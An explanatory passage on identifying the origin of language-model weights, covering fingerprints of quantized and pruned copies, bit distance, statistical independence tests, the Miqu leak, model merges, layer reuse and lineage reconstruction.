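GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.93 at 4 bits and 0.91 at 8 bits, while none of 14 unrelated pairs scored above 0.23. The 8-bit copy's lower score is odd, since its weights should be closer to the original's. The score is evidently not a simple measure of rounding error, and a correlation over eight numbers is coarse.

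The result also depends heavily on the number of groups. With eight groups, the lowest score among six pairs that included quantized, pruned and distilled models was 0.91. It fell to 0.68 with 12 groups and 0.03 with 16. He and colleagues also tried to defeat the fingerprint by changing the weights along the strongest directions. One such change lowered the score to 0.89 while raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 3%.

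Tang and colleagues fingerprint a model by measuring how much each layer changes its internal state. Three GPTQ copies had an average similarity of 0.88 to their originals, while unrelated pairs averaged 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs in their main test. Three older fingerprinting methods also identified every related pair, but at the same threshold they wrongly matched 71% to 100% of the unrelated pairs. A high score for a quantized copy is therefore useful only if unrelated models score much lower.

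An auditor who can query a model but has no access to its files can still test its outputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that make a base model consistently prefer certain tokens, then check whether a suspect model shares those preferences. Across five base models and about 700 quantized or further-trained variants, they report high detection rates and near-zero false-positive rates.

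### Screening thousands of files

A low error rate can still produce many false matches when most of the files are unrelated to K. In a larger test with 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs, He and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.9 caught 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4.44% of the unrelated ones.

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 files, of which 20 come from K. At those rates, the test would find 18 of the 20 but also flag about 443 unrelated files, so only 4% of the matches would be real. A stricter threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated files would reduce the false matches to about 100. It caught 83% of related pairs in the same test, so it would find about 17 of the 20.

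Small experiments cannot show that false matches are rare enough to search a large registry. If a test finds none among 14 unrelated pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. If it finds none among 672, the rate could still be about 0.45%, treating the pairs as independent. At that rate, searching the 447,457 fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would produce about 2,000 false matches. To expect fewer than one, the auditor needs a rate below about 1 in 450,000. The study by He and colleagues leaves the risk of such collisions in large registries for further research.

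A narrow margin makes it hard to choose a threshold. To catch the 4-bit Qwen copy, a *TokenPrint* threshold could be no higher than 0.82, just above the 0.81 between the base and Instruct models. A large collection contains many such pairs, some of which would probably score above 0.82. Raising the threshold would exclude more of them but miss some 4-bit copies. These fingerprints are better for making a shortlist, which the auditor can then check by repeating the recipe or comparing the weights.

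### Setting individual weights to zero

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, and leaves every matrix the same shape. Pruning one of the three weights in the earlier example would turn 0.12, −0.53 and 0.90 into 0, −0.53 and 0.90. (Structured pruning, by contrast, removes whole units or layers.)

Pruning half of K's weights leaves the file at 140 GB because each zero still takes up 2 bytes. A format that marks the zeros with one bit per position and stores only the other weights would need about 79 GB. After pruning, neither tensor-level hashes nor content-defined chunks would match the original, since even the smallest chunk, at 8 KB, holds about 4,000 weights, and some of them would almost certainly have changed.

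Yet this copy is easier to identify than a 4-bit one. Every non-zero weight exactly matches K's at the same position, unless the engineer trains the copy further or adjusts the remaining weights. A successor checkpoint would differ wherever training had changed one of those weights. Cosine similarity would remain high, at about 0.96 if the weights follow a bell curve, because the smallest half contribute little to the sum of squared weights.

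In He and colleagues' test, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B labelled 50% pruned scored 1.0000 against the original. They don't specify whether the pruning was unstructured. The singular values may have changed despite this score, because a correlation is unaffected by any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all eight numbers.

### The Miqu leak

A quantized model leaked in January 2024 shows how these methods work on a real file. VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the 70-billion-parameter model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face on or about 28 January. An anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. It used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and users reported that it approached GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

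Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on X, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced with the date 31 January. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that Mistral "retrained this model from Llama 2", Meta's open-weight model, as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster. Training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

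Mensch also responded on the leaked model's page. In *Might consider attribution*, posted from the account arthurmensch, he proposed an edit to the page instead of demanding its removal. His Hugging Face profile, *Arthur Mensch*, lists the proposal as his. The proposal is first-hand evidence that he believed the model was Mistral's, but his explanation of how it leaked comes from the X post.

Other users soon made more versions. 152334H published *miqu-1-70b-sf*, which they had converted from 5 bits back to 16. This makes the file larger but can't restore the detail lost in rounding. If the contractor expanded K's 4-bit "summer-test" file to 16 bits, it would again take up about 140 GB, but each group of 128 weights would contain at most 16 distinct values. An auditor could look for that pattern.

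Another converted version is alpindale's *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*. One branch of the repository, labelled "q5", contains a 48.8 GB weight file, or about 5.6 bits per weight. In *Conversion to pytorch*, alpindale asked 152334H for the conversion script. 152334H listed the commands and a patch but didn't say which version of llama.cpp they relied on, and warned that one step would change in future versions. Anyone repeating the conversion later might therefore get a different file.

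*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the connection to Llama 2 with a statistical test. It compared Llama 2-70B with a model listed as "miqu-1-70b-pytorch", which is probably alpindale's version. The test pairs up similar hidden units in the two models and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. It gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models had started from independent random weights.

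| Compared with Llama 2-70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b-pytorch | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

The figure for Miqu is a limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which can't represent much smaller numbers at full precision. If the test's assumptions hold, chance is an implausible explanation for a result this extreme, even in a search of all 447,457 fine-tuned models. The other two models have the same architecture as Llama 2-70B but showed no sign of shared origin, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the match.

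The connection survived Mistral's further training, 5-bit quantization and conversion back to ordinary weights. But the test links Miqu only to Llama 2, and many companies have trained models from Llama 2. The link to Mistral comes from Mensch's statement, and an auditor would need Mistral's original checkpoint to confirm it from the weights.

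## Testing whether two models share an origin

The statistical test that linked Miqu to Llama 2 relies on hidden units keeping their positions during ordinary training. When an engineer fine-tunes K, every weight starts at its value in K and moves in small steps. The 17th hidden unit of a block in the fine-tune therefore developed from the 17th unit of the same block in K, and usually still resembles it. If another company trains a model from its own random starting weights, that model's 17th unit has no particular connection to K's, even if both models learned from the same text.

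Wang and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing six models with Llama-3.1-8B, weight by weight. The differences for three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B formed narrow bell curves around zero. The differences were much larger for the other three models, which came from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family and have almost the same architecture. Across several popular families, base models' weights had standard deviations between 0.015 and 0.05, while the changes from fine-tuning had standard deviations of 0.02 or less.

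Even a change at the top of that range leaves the weights clearly similar. Suppose a row in one of K's matrices has 8,192 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and further training adds random changes with the same standard deviation. The cosine similarity between the old and new rows would still be about 0.71. For two unrelated random rows of that length, it would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

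### Counting the bits that differ

Wang and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number, the bit distance. For two models with n weights each, it is the average number of differing bits per weight:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

The i-th weights of the two models are wᵢ and ŵᵢ, and the Hamming distance H between them is the number of bits that differ. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough size, and seven fraction bits that set its exact value within that range.

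| Value | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Bits that differ from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0 |
| 0.50390625 | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | 1 |
| 0.498046875 | 0 | 01111101 | 1111111 | 9 |

A small change to a weight usually affects only its last few bits. The bottom row is an exception because the change crosses a power of two and flips nine bits. Such jumps have little effect on an average over billions of weights.

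The researchers computed this distance for pairs among 311 models from the Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, then linked every pair that fell below a threshold. Models of the same family formed dense groups, with few links between groups. Within a family, models differed mostly in the last bits of the fraction and almost never in the sign bit. Between families, the differences were spread almost evenly across all 16 bits.

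Pairs from different families had distances above 6. If every bit were a coin toss, the distance would be 8. For a base model and its fine-tune, Wang and colleagues give an expected range of 3.5 to 6 in one place and 1.5 to 6 in another. Both ranges come from simulations in which the weights and the changes to them follow bell-shaped distributions, not from measured pairs. Neither lower limit can be exact, since a fine-tune that changed nothing would have a distance of zero.

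Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which classified 93.5% of pairs correctly. A threshold of 6 would have caught more heavily trained relatives, but it would also have grouped Llama-3 with Llama-3.1, which are about 4 apart and which they count as separate families. However, a distance so far below 6 would be surprising for two models with separate random initializations, so Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 may share an origin despite being labeled as separate.

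The same comparison can save storage. The researchers' BitX method stores a fine-tune as the XOR of its weights and its base's weights, which is 0 where their bits agree and 1 where they differ. Most of the bits are 0, so ordinary compression software shrinks the result well, and another XOR with the base restores the fine-tune exactly. Combined with the removal of repeated files and tensors, BitX reduced the researchers' 20 TB collection by 49.5%.

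If K's developer stored its fine-tunes this way, loading the customer-support model from storage would require reading K's tensors too, so a log of tensor reads would show K's digests each time. The storage system also records which base each compressed model needs, so it would keep a partial record of which models descend from which.

Bit distance works only if both models have the same shapes and number format and every weight is in its original position. It also gives no probability that a match arose by chance.

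### An exact test of independence

Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis, the assumption their test tries to refute, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when each model began from its own random weights. Two models trained on identical data count as independent if different random seeds determined their starting weights. K's 8-billion-parameter student also counts as independent of K, because it started from its own random weights.

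The test gets its probabilities from the arbitrary order of hidden units. Before training, every unit in a block has weights drawn from the same distribution, so all orders are equally likely. With common training algorithms, shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterward. K's training was therefore as likely to produce any shuffled copy of K as K itself, which is why statisticians call the copies exchangeable.

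If a suspect model is independent of K, it should resemble K no more than it resembles copies of K whose units have been shuffled. An auditor could make 99 such copies, then rank K and the copies by their similarity to the suspect. K has a 1% chance of ranking highest if the suspect is unrelated. If the suspect is a fine-tune of K, K almost certainly ranks highest, because shuffling misaligns the copies' units with the suspect's.

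With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and every extra copy requires another full comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a method that calculates the probability directly:

1. Take the matrix U from the same block of both models. It has one row per hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of K's matrix and every row of the suspect's.
3. Pair each of K's rows with a different row of the suspect's, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity.
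4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the positions of the paired units, r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between K's i-th unit and its partner.
5. Convert r to a p-value by comparing r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) with a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
6. Repeat this for all L blocks and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which compares −2Σ ln pₗ with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

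Fisher's method requires independent p-values. The blocks' p-values are independent because shuffling the units in one block does not affect the others. Modest evidence from many blocks can then add up. For example, if each of 32 blocks has a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is about 1 in 60 million.

The p-values are exact only if K's initialisation and training treated all hidden units alike. A learning rate that depended on a unit's position, for example, would break this condition. No such condition applies to the suspect, so K's developer can rely on the result without trusting whoever made the suspect.

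### From four hidden units to thousands

Suppose a block has only four hidden units, and step 2 gives these invented similarities:

| | Suspect's unit 1 | Suspect's unit 2 | Suspect's unit 3 | Suspect's unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K's unit 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| K's unit 2 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| K's unit 3 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| K's unit 4 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

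The best pairing joins each unit to the one with the same number, so every dᵢ is zero and r = 1. With only four units, counting orders is easier than using the formula in step 5. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, all equally likely if the models are unrelated, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1/24, or about 4%.

If units 3 and 4 had swapped partners, r would be 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8. Four of the 24 orders give an r at least that high, so the p-value would be about 17%.

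The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of units, from about 3.6 million for 10 units to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. One of K's blocks has 28,672 units, so a perfect match by chance is practically impossible. The match doesn't need to be close to perfect, because with that many units a correlation of only 0.05 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷.

Such small p-values let an auditor search a large registry, which was a problem with the fingerprints of quantized models. If the auditor tested K against every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face and accepted only p-values below 10⁻⁸, the expected number of false matches would be less than 0.01. The test requires models of the same architecture, so the auditor would exclude most of those models before running it.

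### Results on related and unrelated models

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, six of which were base models. The 69 related pairs all had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the same computational limit as for Miqu. The result was the same when they matched the units' activations (their outputs on sample inputs) instead of their weights. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were roughly uniform between 0 and 1, as expected.

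One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model. Its developers started from Code Llama, which Meta had trained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues counted 750 billion tokens of training between Llama 2 and Llemma, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training.

The study also measured how much the models' predictions differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token probabilities. The table gives the logarithm of this divergence, so a lower number means more similar predictions.

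| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | Log of output divergence | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.16 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

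Similar outputs are poor evidence that one model descends from another, because two models can learn the same predictions from similar text. The model whose outputs are closest to Llama 2's is the original Llama, which started from separate random weights. A similarity threshold loose enough to match Llemma to Llama 2 would also match the original Llama, Amber and Vicuna 1.1. TokenPrint had the same weakness, as separately trained Pythia models scored higher than real fine-tunes.

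To check whether shared training data could produce a false match, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the p-values from their weights were 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82, so the test showed no match. But at every stage their outputs were more alike than those of Llama 2 and any of its fine-tunes in the table. That comparison is rough because the two architectures use different vocabularies.

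This control covers only an early stage of training, because 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training tokens. The exact test does not depend on the control, because its mathematical guarantee holds for any training data.

### When the units are in a different order

The exact test fails if an engineer reorders the suspect's hidden units after training, because corresponding units no longer have the same positions. Zhu and colleagues' robust version relies on each unit in a gated block having a row in both G and U. They conjecture that reordering the rows of G without reordering those of U in the same way changes the output.

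The robust version runs the same text through both models and records every unit's gate values, Gx, and up-projection values, Ux. It pairs up the two models' units by their gate values, then again by their up-projection values, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of pairs.

Suppose someone rearranges K's four-unit block into the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The exact test compares this with 1, 2, 3, 4. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so r = 1 − (6 × 10)/60 = 0, and the test finds no connection. In the robust test, the gate values and the up-projection values both pair the units in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so r = 1. For unrelated models, there is usually no reason for the two pairings to agree.

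This version no longer guarantees an exact p-value. Reordering K's units changes both pairings in the same way, so every shuffled copy gets the same score as K, and ranking K among the copies gives no information. Also, no known rule makes the two pairings independent when the models are unrelated. The two rows of a hidden unit are trained together, so unrelated models might develop units that resemble each other in both rows.

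In practice, the scores behaved like p-values. They were close to uniform for the 141 unrelated pairs and below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all the related ones. There were no false matches, but with so few unrelated pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-match rate is still about 2%.

The OLMo control matters more for this version, and its results are slightly less reassuring. The robust score fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training continued. One score of 0.03 among several is not unusual, but ruling out a trend would require a longer training run.

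The robust test also works on models without gated blocks. The researchers train a gated block to imitate each model's original block, then compare the imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor, GPT, scored 0.36.

### Comparing embeddings and attention matrices

In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare other parts of a model, namely its word embeddings and the query and key matrices in its attention layers. They chose these because the architecture limits how much anyone can rearrange them without changing the model's output. One can reorder the embedding dimensions, flip their signs or scale them all by the same factor. The query and key matrices also allow certain rotations.

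AWM first matches the two models' embedding dimensions, using the tokens in both vocabularies, to find any that have been reordered or had their signs flipped. It applies the same changes to one model's query and key matrices so that they line up with the other's. It then compares each pair of matrices with centred kernel alignment (CKA) and averages the results.

CKA replaces a matrix X with XXᵀ, a table of the inner products between its rows, and measures how well two such tables agree. This cancels rotations. If R is a rotation, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

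(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Zeng and colleagues tested 60 pairs of related models, ten for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, long further pretraining, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning, and upcycling, which turns a model into several specialised parts. They made 90 unrelated pairs from ten models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion. No unrelated pair had a similarity above 1.5%. The similarity between Llama 2-7B and each of eight fine-tunes was between 96.8% and 99.99%.

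The next table shows what share of related pairs each method found when it wrongly matched at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | All related pairs | After long further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Embeddings, query and key matrices | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 86.7% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | Spread of attention weights, layer by layer | 75% | 30% |
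| Plain cosine similarity | All weights in their original positions | 43.3% | 60% |
| REEF | Internal representations of the same inputs | 30% | 20% |

Some related pairs came much closer to the unrelated ones than the perfect score suggests. The study reports each pair's distance from the unrelated average in standard deviations. Converted back, the similarity is about 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and about 4% for a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from a Llama 8B model. Both are above the 1.5% maximum for unrelated pairs.

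AWM takes less than 30 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card, and can compare models with different numbers of layers. But it gives a similarity score instead of a p-value. It produced no false matches in 90 pairs, but its false-match rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is probably greater because the same 20 models appear repeatedly in those pairs.

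### Searching for traces of the random seed

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's outputs for traces of its starting weights. Even an untrained model predicts some tokens more often than others, and its seed determines which ones. When the researchers gave random inputs to an untrained Llama-style model, about 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of its predictions.

To compare two models, SeedPrints:

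1. gives both the same random inputs, made of random numbers instead of real words;
2. lists the output dimensions with the lowest average values in each model and keeps those on both lists;
3. checks, for each dimension, whether both models rank the inputs in a similar order, using a measure called Kendall's tau;
4. tests whether these correlations are higher than those between columns of random noise, and counts a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

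The traces are faint. In one training run, the correlation with the untrained model was only about 0.006, though it stayed above the random baseline. Four small models trained on about 10 billion tokens each matched its own untrained version, and untrained models from different seeds did not match each other.

Among larger models, SeedPrints identified five descendants of Llama 2-7B, but further training weakened the evidence. The p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for WizardMath, which was trained on another 1.8 billion tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion. A cut-off of 0.01 is too loose for searching Hugging Face, where it would produce about 4,500 false matches even if the p-values were accurate. A cut-off of 10⁻⁸ would miss Code Llama, which Zhu and colleagues' exact test identified easily.

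### Do fingerprints follow training data?

Tong and colleagues argue that earlier fingerprints largely reflect similar training data rather than common origin. In their main experiment, they trained a small base model on web text, then continued training it on either children's stories or program code. They made decoys by giving the same further training to a model from another seed, trained on the same web text in a different order.

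A fingerprint should match the base with its descendants and reject the decoys. The table shows the scores of four earlier methods, with 0.8 as the cut-off for a match.

| Method | Descendant, stories | Decoy, stories | Descendant, code | Decoy, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| REEF | 0.759 | 0.658 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| Plain cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.332 | 0.585 | 0.301 |
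| HuRef | 0.996 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.026 |

All four earlier methods missed the descendant trained on code, while SeedPrints classified all four models correctly. If the earlier methods mainly tracked training data, they should also have matched the decoys, but only one of the eight decoy scores passed the cut-off. Plain cosine similarity and HuRef scored the code descendant well above the code decoy, so a lower cut-off would have separated the two models. For these two methods, the experiment is better evidence that heavy training weakens a fingerprint than that the fingerprint depends on the training data.

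The criticism fits REEF better, because REEF scored the code decoy slightly above the true descendant. In Zeng and colleagues' study, REEF also gave Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which have separate origins, a similarity of 94.8%, while AWM gave the same pair 0.7%.

The criticism does not apply to Zhu and colleagues' exact test, which was not among the four. In their control, the exact test did not match two OLMo models that had the same training data but different origins. It also matched Llemma to Llama 2 after long training on code and mathematics, a large shift from Llama 2's general text. The criticism is harder to dismiss for the robust version, which has no mathematical guarantee and whose control ended after 18 billion training tokens.

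SeedPrints has also been tested only briefly. Tong and colleagues report that training on identical data in the same order did not make different seeds' fingerprints converge. However, in each of the four pairs they present as evidence, only one model had been trained, and the other was an untrained model from a different seed. The decoys are a better control because they and the base had all trained on the same web text.

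On public models, SeedPrints had no clear advantage over the best of the methods it criticises. In LeafBench, a benchmark of 58 models, related pairs scored higher than unrelated ones 99.2% of the time with SeedPrints, 99.4% with HuRef and 99.5% with Intrinsic.

### What a match means

Suppose the exact test compares K with another company's model and gives a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The two models almost certainly have a common origin, but either developer may have started from the other's model, or both may have started from a third. The test can't distinguish these cases, because swapping the two models gives the same score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

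A match also does not show who copied the weights or whether they had permission. The other company could have licensed K, received it from an employee or downloaded it after a leak.

The auditor should therefore find out how K's weights were initialized. If K's developer started from a public model such as Llama 2, any other descendant of Llama 2 could match K even if nobody copied K. If reliable records show that K started from new random weights, a match means the other model contains weights from K's training run, either from K or from an earlier checkpoint.

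A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because someone who knows how a test works may be able to alter a model's weights to evade it.

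## Finding the parent: merged models, reused layers and neighbouring checkpoints

K's developer can learn from a match on common origin that a suspect model contains weights from K's training run, but not which member of K's family the suspect came from. If it came from the customer-support fine-tune, the auditor should ask who had access to that file, which may be many more people than had access to K.

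### K's family tree

Suppose K's family includes these models:

```
K (trained from new random weights)
├── Support (K fine-tuned on customer-support chats)
│   └── Airline (Support fine-tuned on one airline's chats)
└── Code (K fine-tuned on program code)
```

The independence test would match every pair here, in either order. In Zhu and colleagues' study, only 15 of the 21 models were fine-tunes, so at most 15 of the 69 matches can link a model to its immediate parent. The rest link siblings, cousins, or models two or more steps apart.

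The distance between two models' weights is more informative. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. With billions of weights, two unrelated changes are almost exactly perpendicular, so their distances combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle. If Support is 3 units from K and Airline is another 4 units from Support, then K and Airline are about √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart.

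| Pair | Relation | Independence test | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and Support | Parent and child | Match | 3 |
| K and Code | Parent and child | Match | 4 |
| Support and Airline | Parent and child | Match | 4 |
| K and Airline | Grandparent and grandchild | Match | 5 |
| Support and Code | Siblings | Match | 5 |
| Airline and Code | Niece and aunt | Match | 6.4 |

Two siblings can be 5 units apart, as can a grandparent and grandchild, so a single distance can't identify how two models are related. Comparing three models narrows the possibilities. Among K, Support and Airline, the longest distance is between K and Airline, so Support lies between them. But the distances would be the same whether K came first and Airline last, Airline came first and K last, or Support was the parent of both. The auditor needs an outside fact, such as a record that K started from random weights, to determine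 which model came first.

### The arithmetic of merging

A merge has more than one parent. The simplest kind is a weighted average of two models, A and B:

merged weight = α × (weight in A) + (1 − α) × (weight in B)

Take one weight that is 0.50 in K, 0.54 in Support and 0.47 in Code. An equal average of Support and Code gives 0.505.

Another method adds each fine-tune's difference from the base to the base itself. Support's difference from K is +0.04 and Code's is −0.03, so adding both to K gives 0.51. Adding half of each gives 0.505, the same as averaging Support and Code. Two engineers could therefore produce the same file even if only one of them used K as an input.

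If K was merged with Code, the result has the value 0.485 at this position. That is K's value plus half of Code's change, so the merge looks like a fine-tune of K that stopped halfway to Code.

Engineers usually merge models that share a base. Averaging models from separate random starts would blend hidden units that do different jobs.

The independence test matches a merge of Support and Code to K, Support, Code and Airline alike, so it can't show which models were merged. Looking for the nearest model doesn't show this either. In the example above, the equal average is 2.5 units from each of Support, Code and K. This tie occurs for any equal merge of two fine-tunes whose changes are perpendicular, because the midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners.

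An auditor who holds both suspected parents can run a better test. Treat each model as one long list of weights and solve for the mixing proportion:

α = (M − B)·(A − B) / |A − B|²

Here M is the suspected merge, and the dot means multiplying the lists position by position and adding the products. For the single weight above, α = 0.035/0.07 = 0.5. If one value of α reproduces all 70 billion weights to within rounding error, M almost certainly lies on the line between the two models.

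Even then, Support and Code might not be the immediate parents. Two earlier merges of them, in proportions 25:75 and 75:25, would average to the same file. The equation also fails for merging methods that discard small changes or settle conflicts between the parents weight by weight. A merge therefore needs a record of all its parents, their proportions and the method.

A developer can also prepare a model for merging. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) marks a model by training it to give a chosen answer to a secret prompt, and simulates merging during training so that the mark will survive it. These marks survived merges of up to seven models. Such a mark can show that a marked model was among the ancestors, but it can't identify the other parents or distinguish the marked model from its descendants.

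### Testing one layer at a time

Some models reuse only part of another model. Structured pruning, for example, removes whole layers or hidden units, so the pruned model no longer has the same shape as the original. Zhu and colleagues handle this by running their robust test on every pair of blocks, one from each model.

Meta reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. The 8B model has 32 blocks with 14,336 hidden units each, while the 3B model has 28 blocks with 8,192 each. Comparing every 8B block with every 3B block takes 896 tests. The researchers counted scores below 0.0001 as matches. If the scores behave like p-values, they should expect about 0.09 false matches across all the tests.

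Each of the 28 blocks in the 3B model matched a block in the 8B model, in the original order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, so Meta apparently removed every sixth block, starting with block 11. The surviving hidden units came from throughout the original blocks, not just the first 8,192 positions.

The 1B model has 16 blocks, of which 13 matched:

| Blocks in Llama 3.2-1B | Matching blocks in Llama 3.1-8B |
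|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1–6 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 |
| 12, 13, 14 | No match |
| 15, 16 | 31, 32 |

The matches in the second row are three blocks apart. Continuing the pattern gives blocks 24, 27 and 30, one for each of the three unmatched blocks. The unmatched blocks probably came from these, and later training may have obscured the connection.

Other pruned models gave similar results. In Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 23 of 24 blocks matched blocks of Llama 2-7B. In a version of Llama 3.1-8B that Nvidia cut to 16 blocks, the blocks matched blocks 1 to 15 and block 32 of the original, so Nvidia had removed blocks 16 to 31.

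Developers can also add layers. To make SOLAR-10.7B, Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model with Mistral 7B's weights, removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, and stacked what remained. The result had 48 layers, with layers 9 to 24 of the original appearing twice. Upstage then trained the model further. If that training didn't change the layers too much, a block-by-block test should match each of those 16 original layers to two places in SOLAR.

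The test can also compare individual matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that reuses some layers from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues used the version of the test that compares weights to check its embedding table and the individual matrices of its first block against Mistral's.

| Part of the model | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding table | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention: query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
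| Attention: key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention: value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention: output | 0.010 |
| Gated block: G | 0.517 |
| Gated block: U | 0.716 |
| Gated block: D | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The embeddings and most of the attention matrices are clearly related to Mistral's. The evidence for the attention output is weak, because one p-value of 0.01 among eight tests is not very surprising. The gated block is puzzling because D matches but G and U do not. The three matrices work together, so copying D alone would make little sense.

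The robust test can match two blocks even if nobody copied the weights, because one block may have been trained to imitate the other's outputs. The researchers replaced each of the 32 gated blocks in Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with a block twice as wide. They trained each replacement from random weights to imitate the block it replaced. All 32 still matched Llama 2, with scores below 10⁻²⁶. This also makes the test hard to evade.

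### Which model came first

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *On the Origin of Llamas*, try to reconstruct family trees of models from their weights. They use the distance between models' weights to decide which models are neighbours, and the frequency of extreme weight values to decide which neighbour came first. That frequency tends to move steadily in one direction during training, though the direction depends on the kind of training. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both measurements. Because each model in the tree can have only one parent, the tree cannot correctly represent a merged model, which has more than one.

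In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (USENIX Security 2026), Shang, Li and colleagues present a method for checking a proposed relationship between models. They measure how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters and use test inputs to summarise the change in its knowledge as a list of numbers. They then check whether the summaries for the different models add up as the claimed lineage requires. They report reliable results for classifiers, image generators and language models, including when someone tries to deceive the test. For K, this method could help to check a claim that Airline came from Support, but someone has to propose Support as the parent first.

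### Measuring how far a model has moved

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, August 2026) uses one measurement to identify a model's family and another to detect differences within it.

The family score, called Trace, uses the size of each matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For each of seven kinds of matrix, such as the attention queries, this gives a list with one number per layer. If the two models have different numbers of layers, the researchers stretch the shorter list to the length of the longer one. They then correlate the two models' lists for each kind of matrix and average the seven correlations.

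The 27 pairs of models from different developers averaged 0.311. Ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, averaged 0.650, with a maximum of 0.930. Every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997, so a threshold between 0.930 and 0.997 separated these pairs from all the others.

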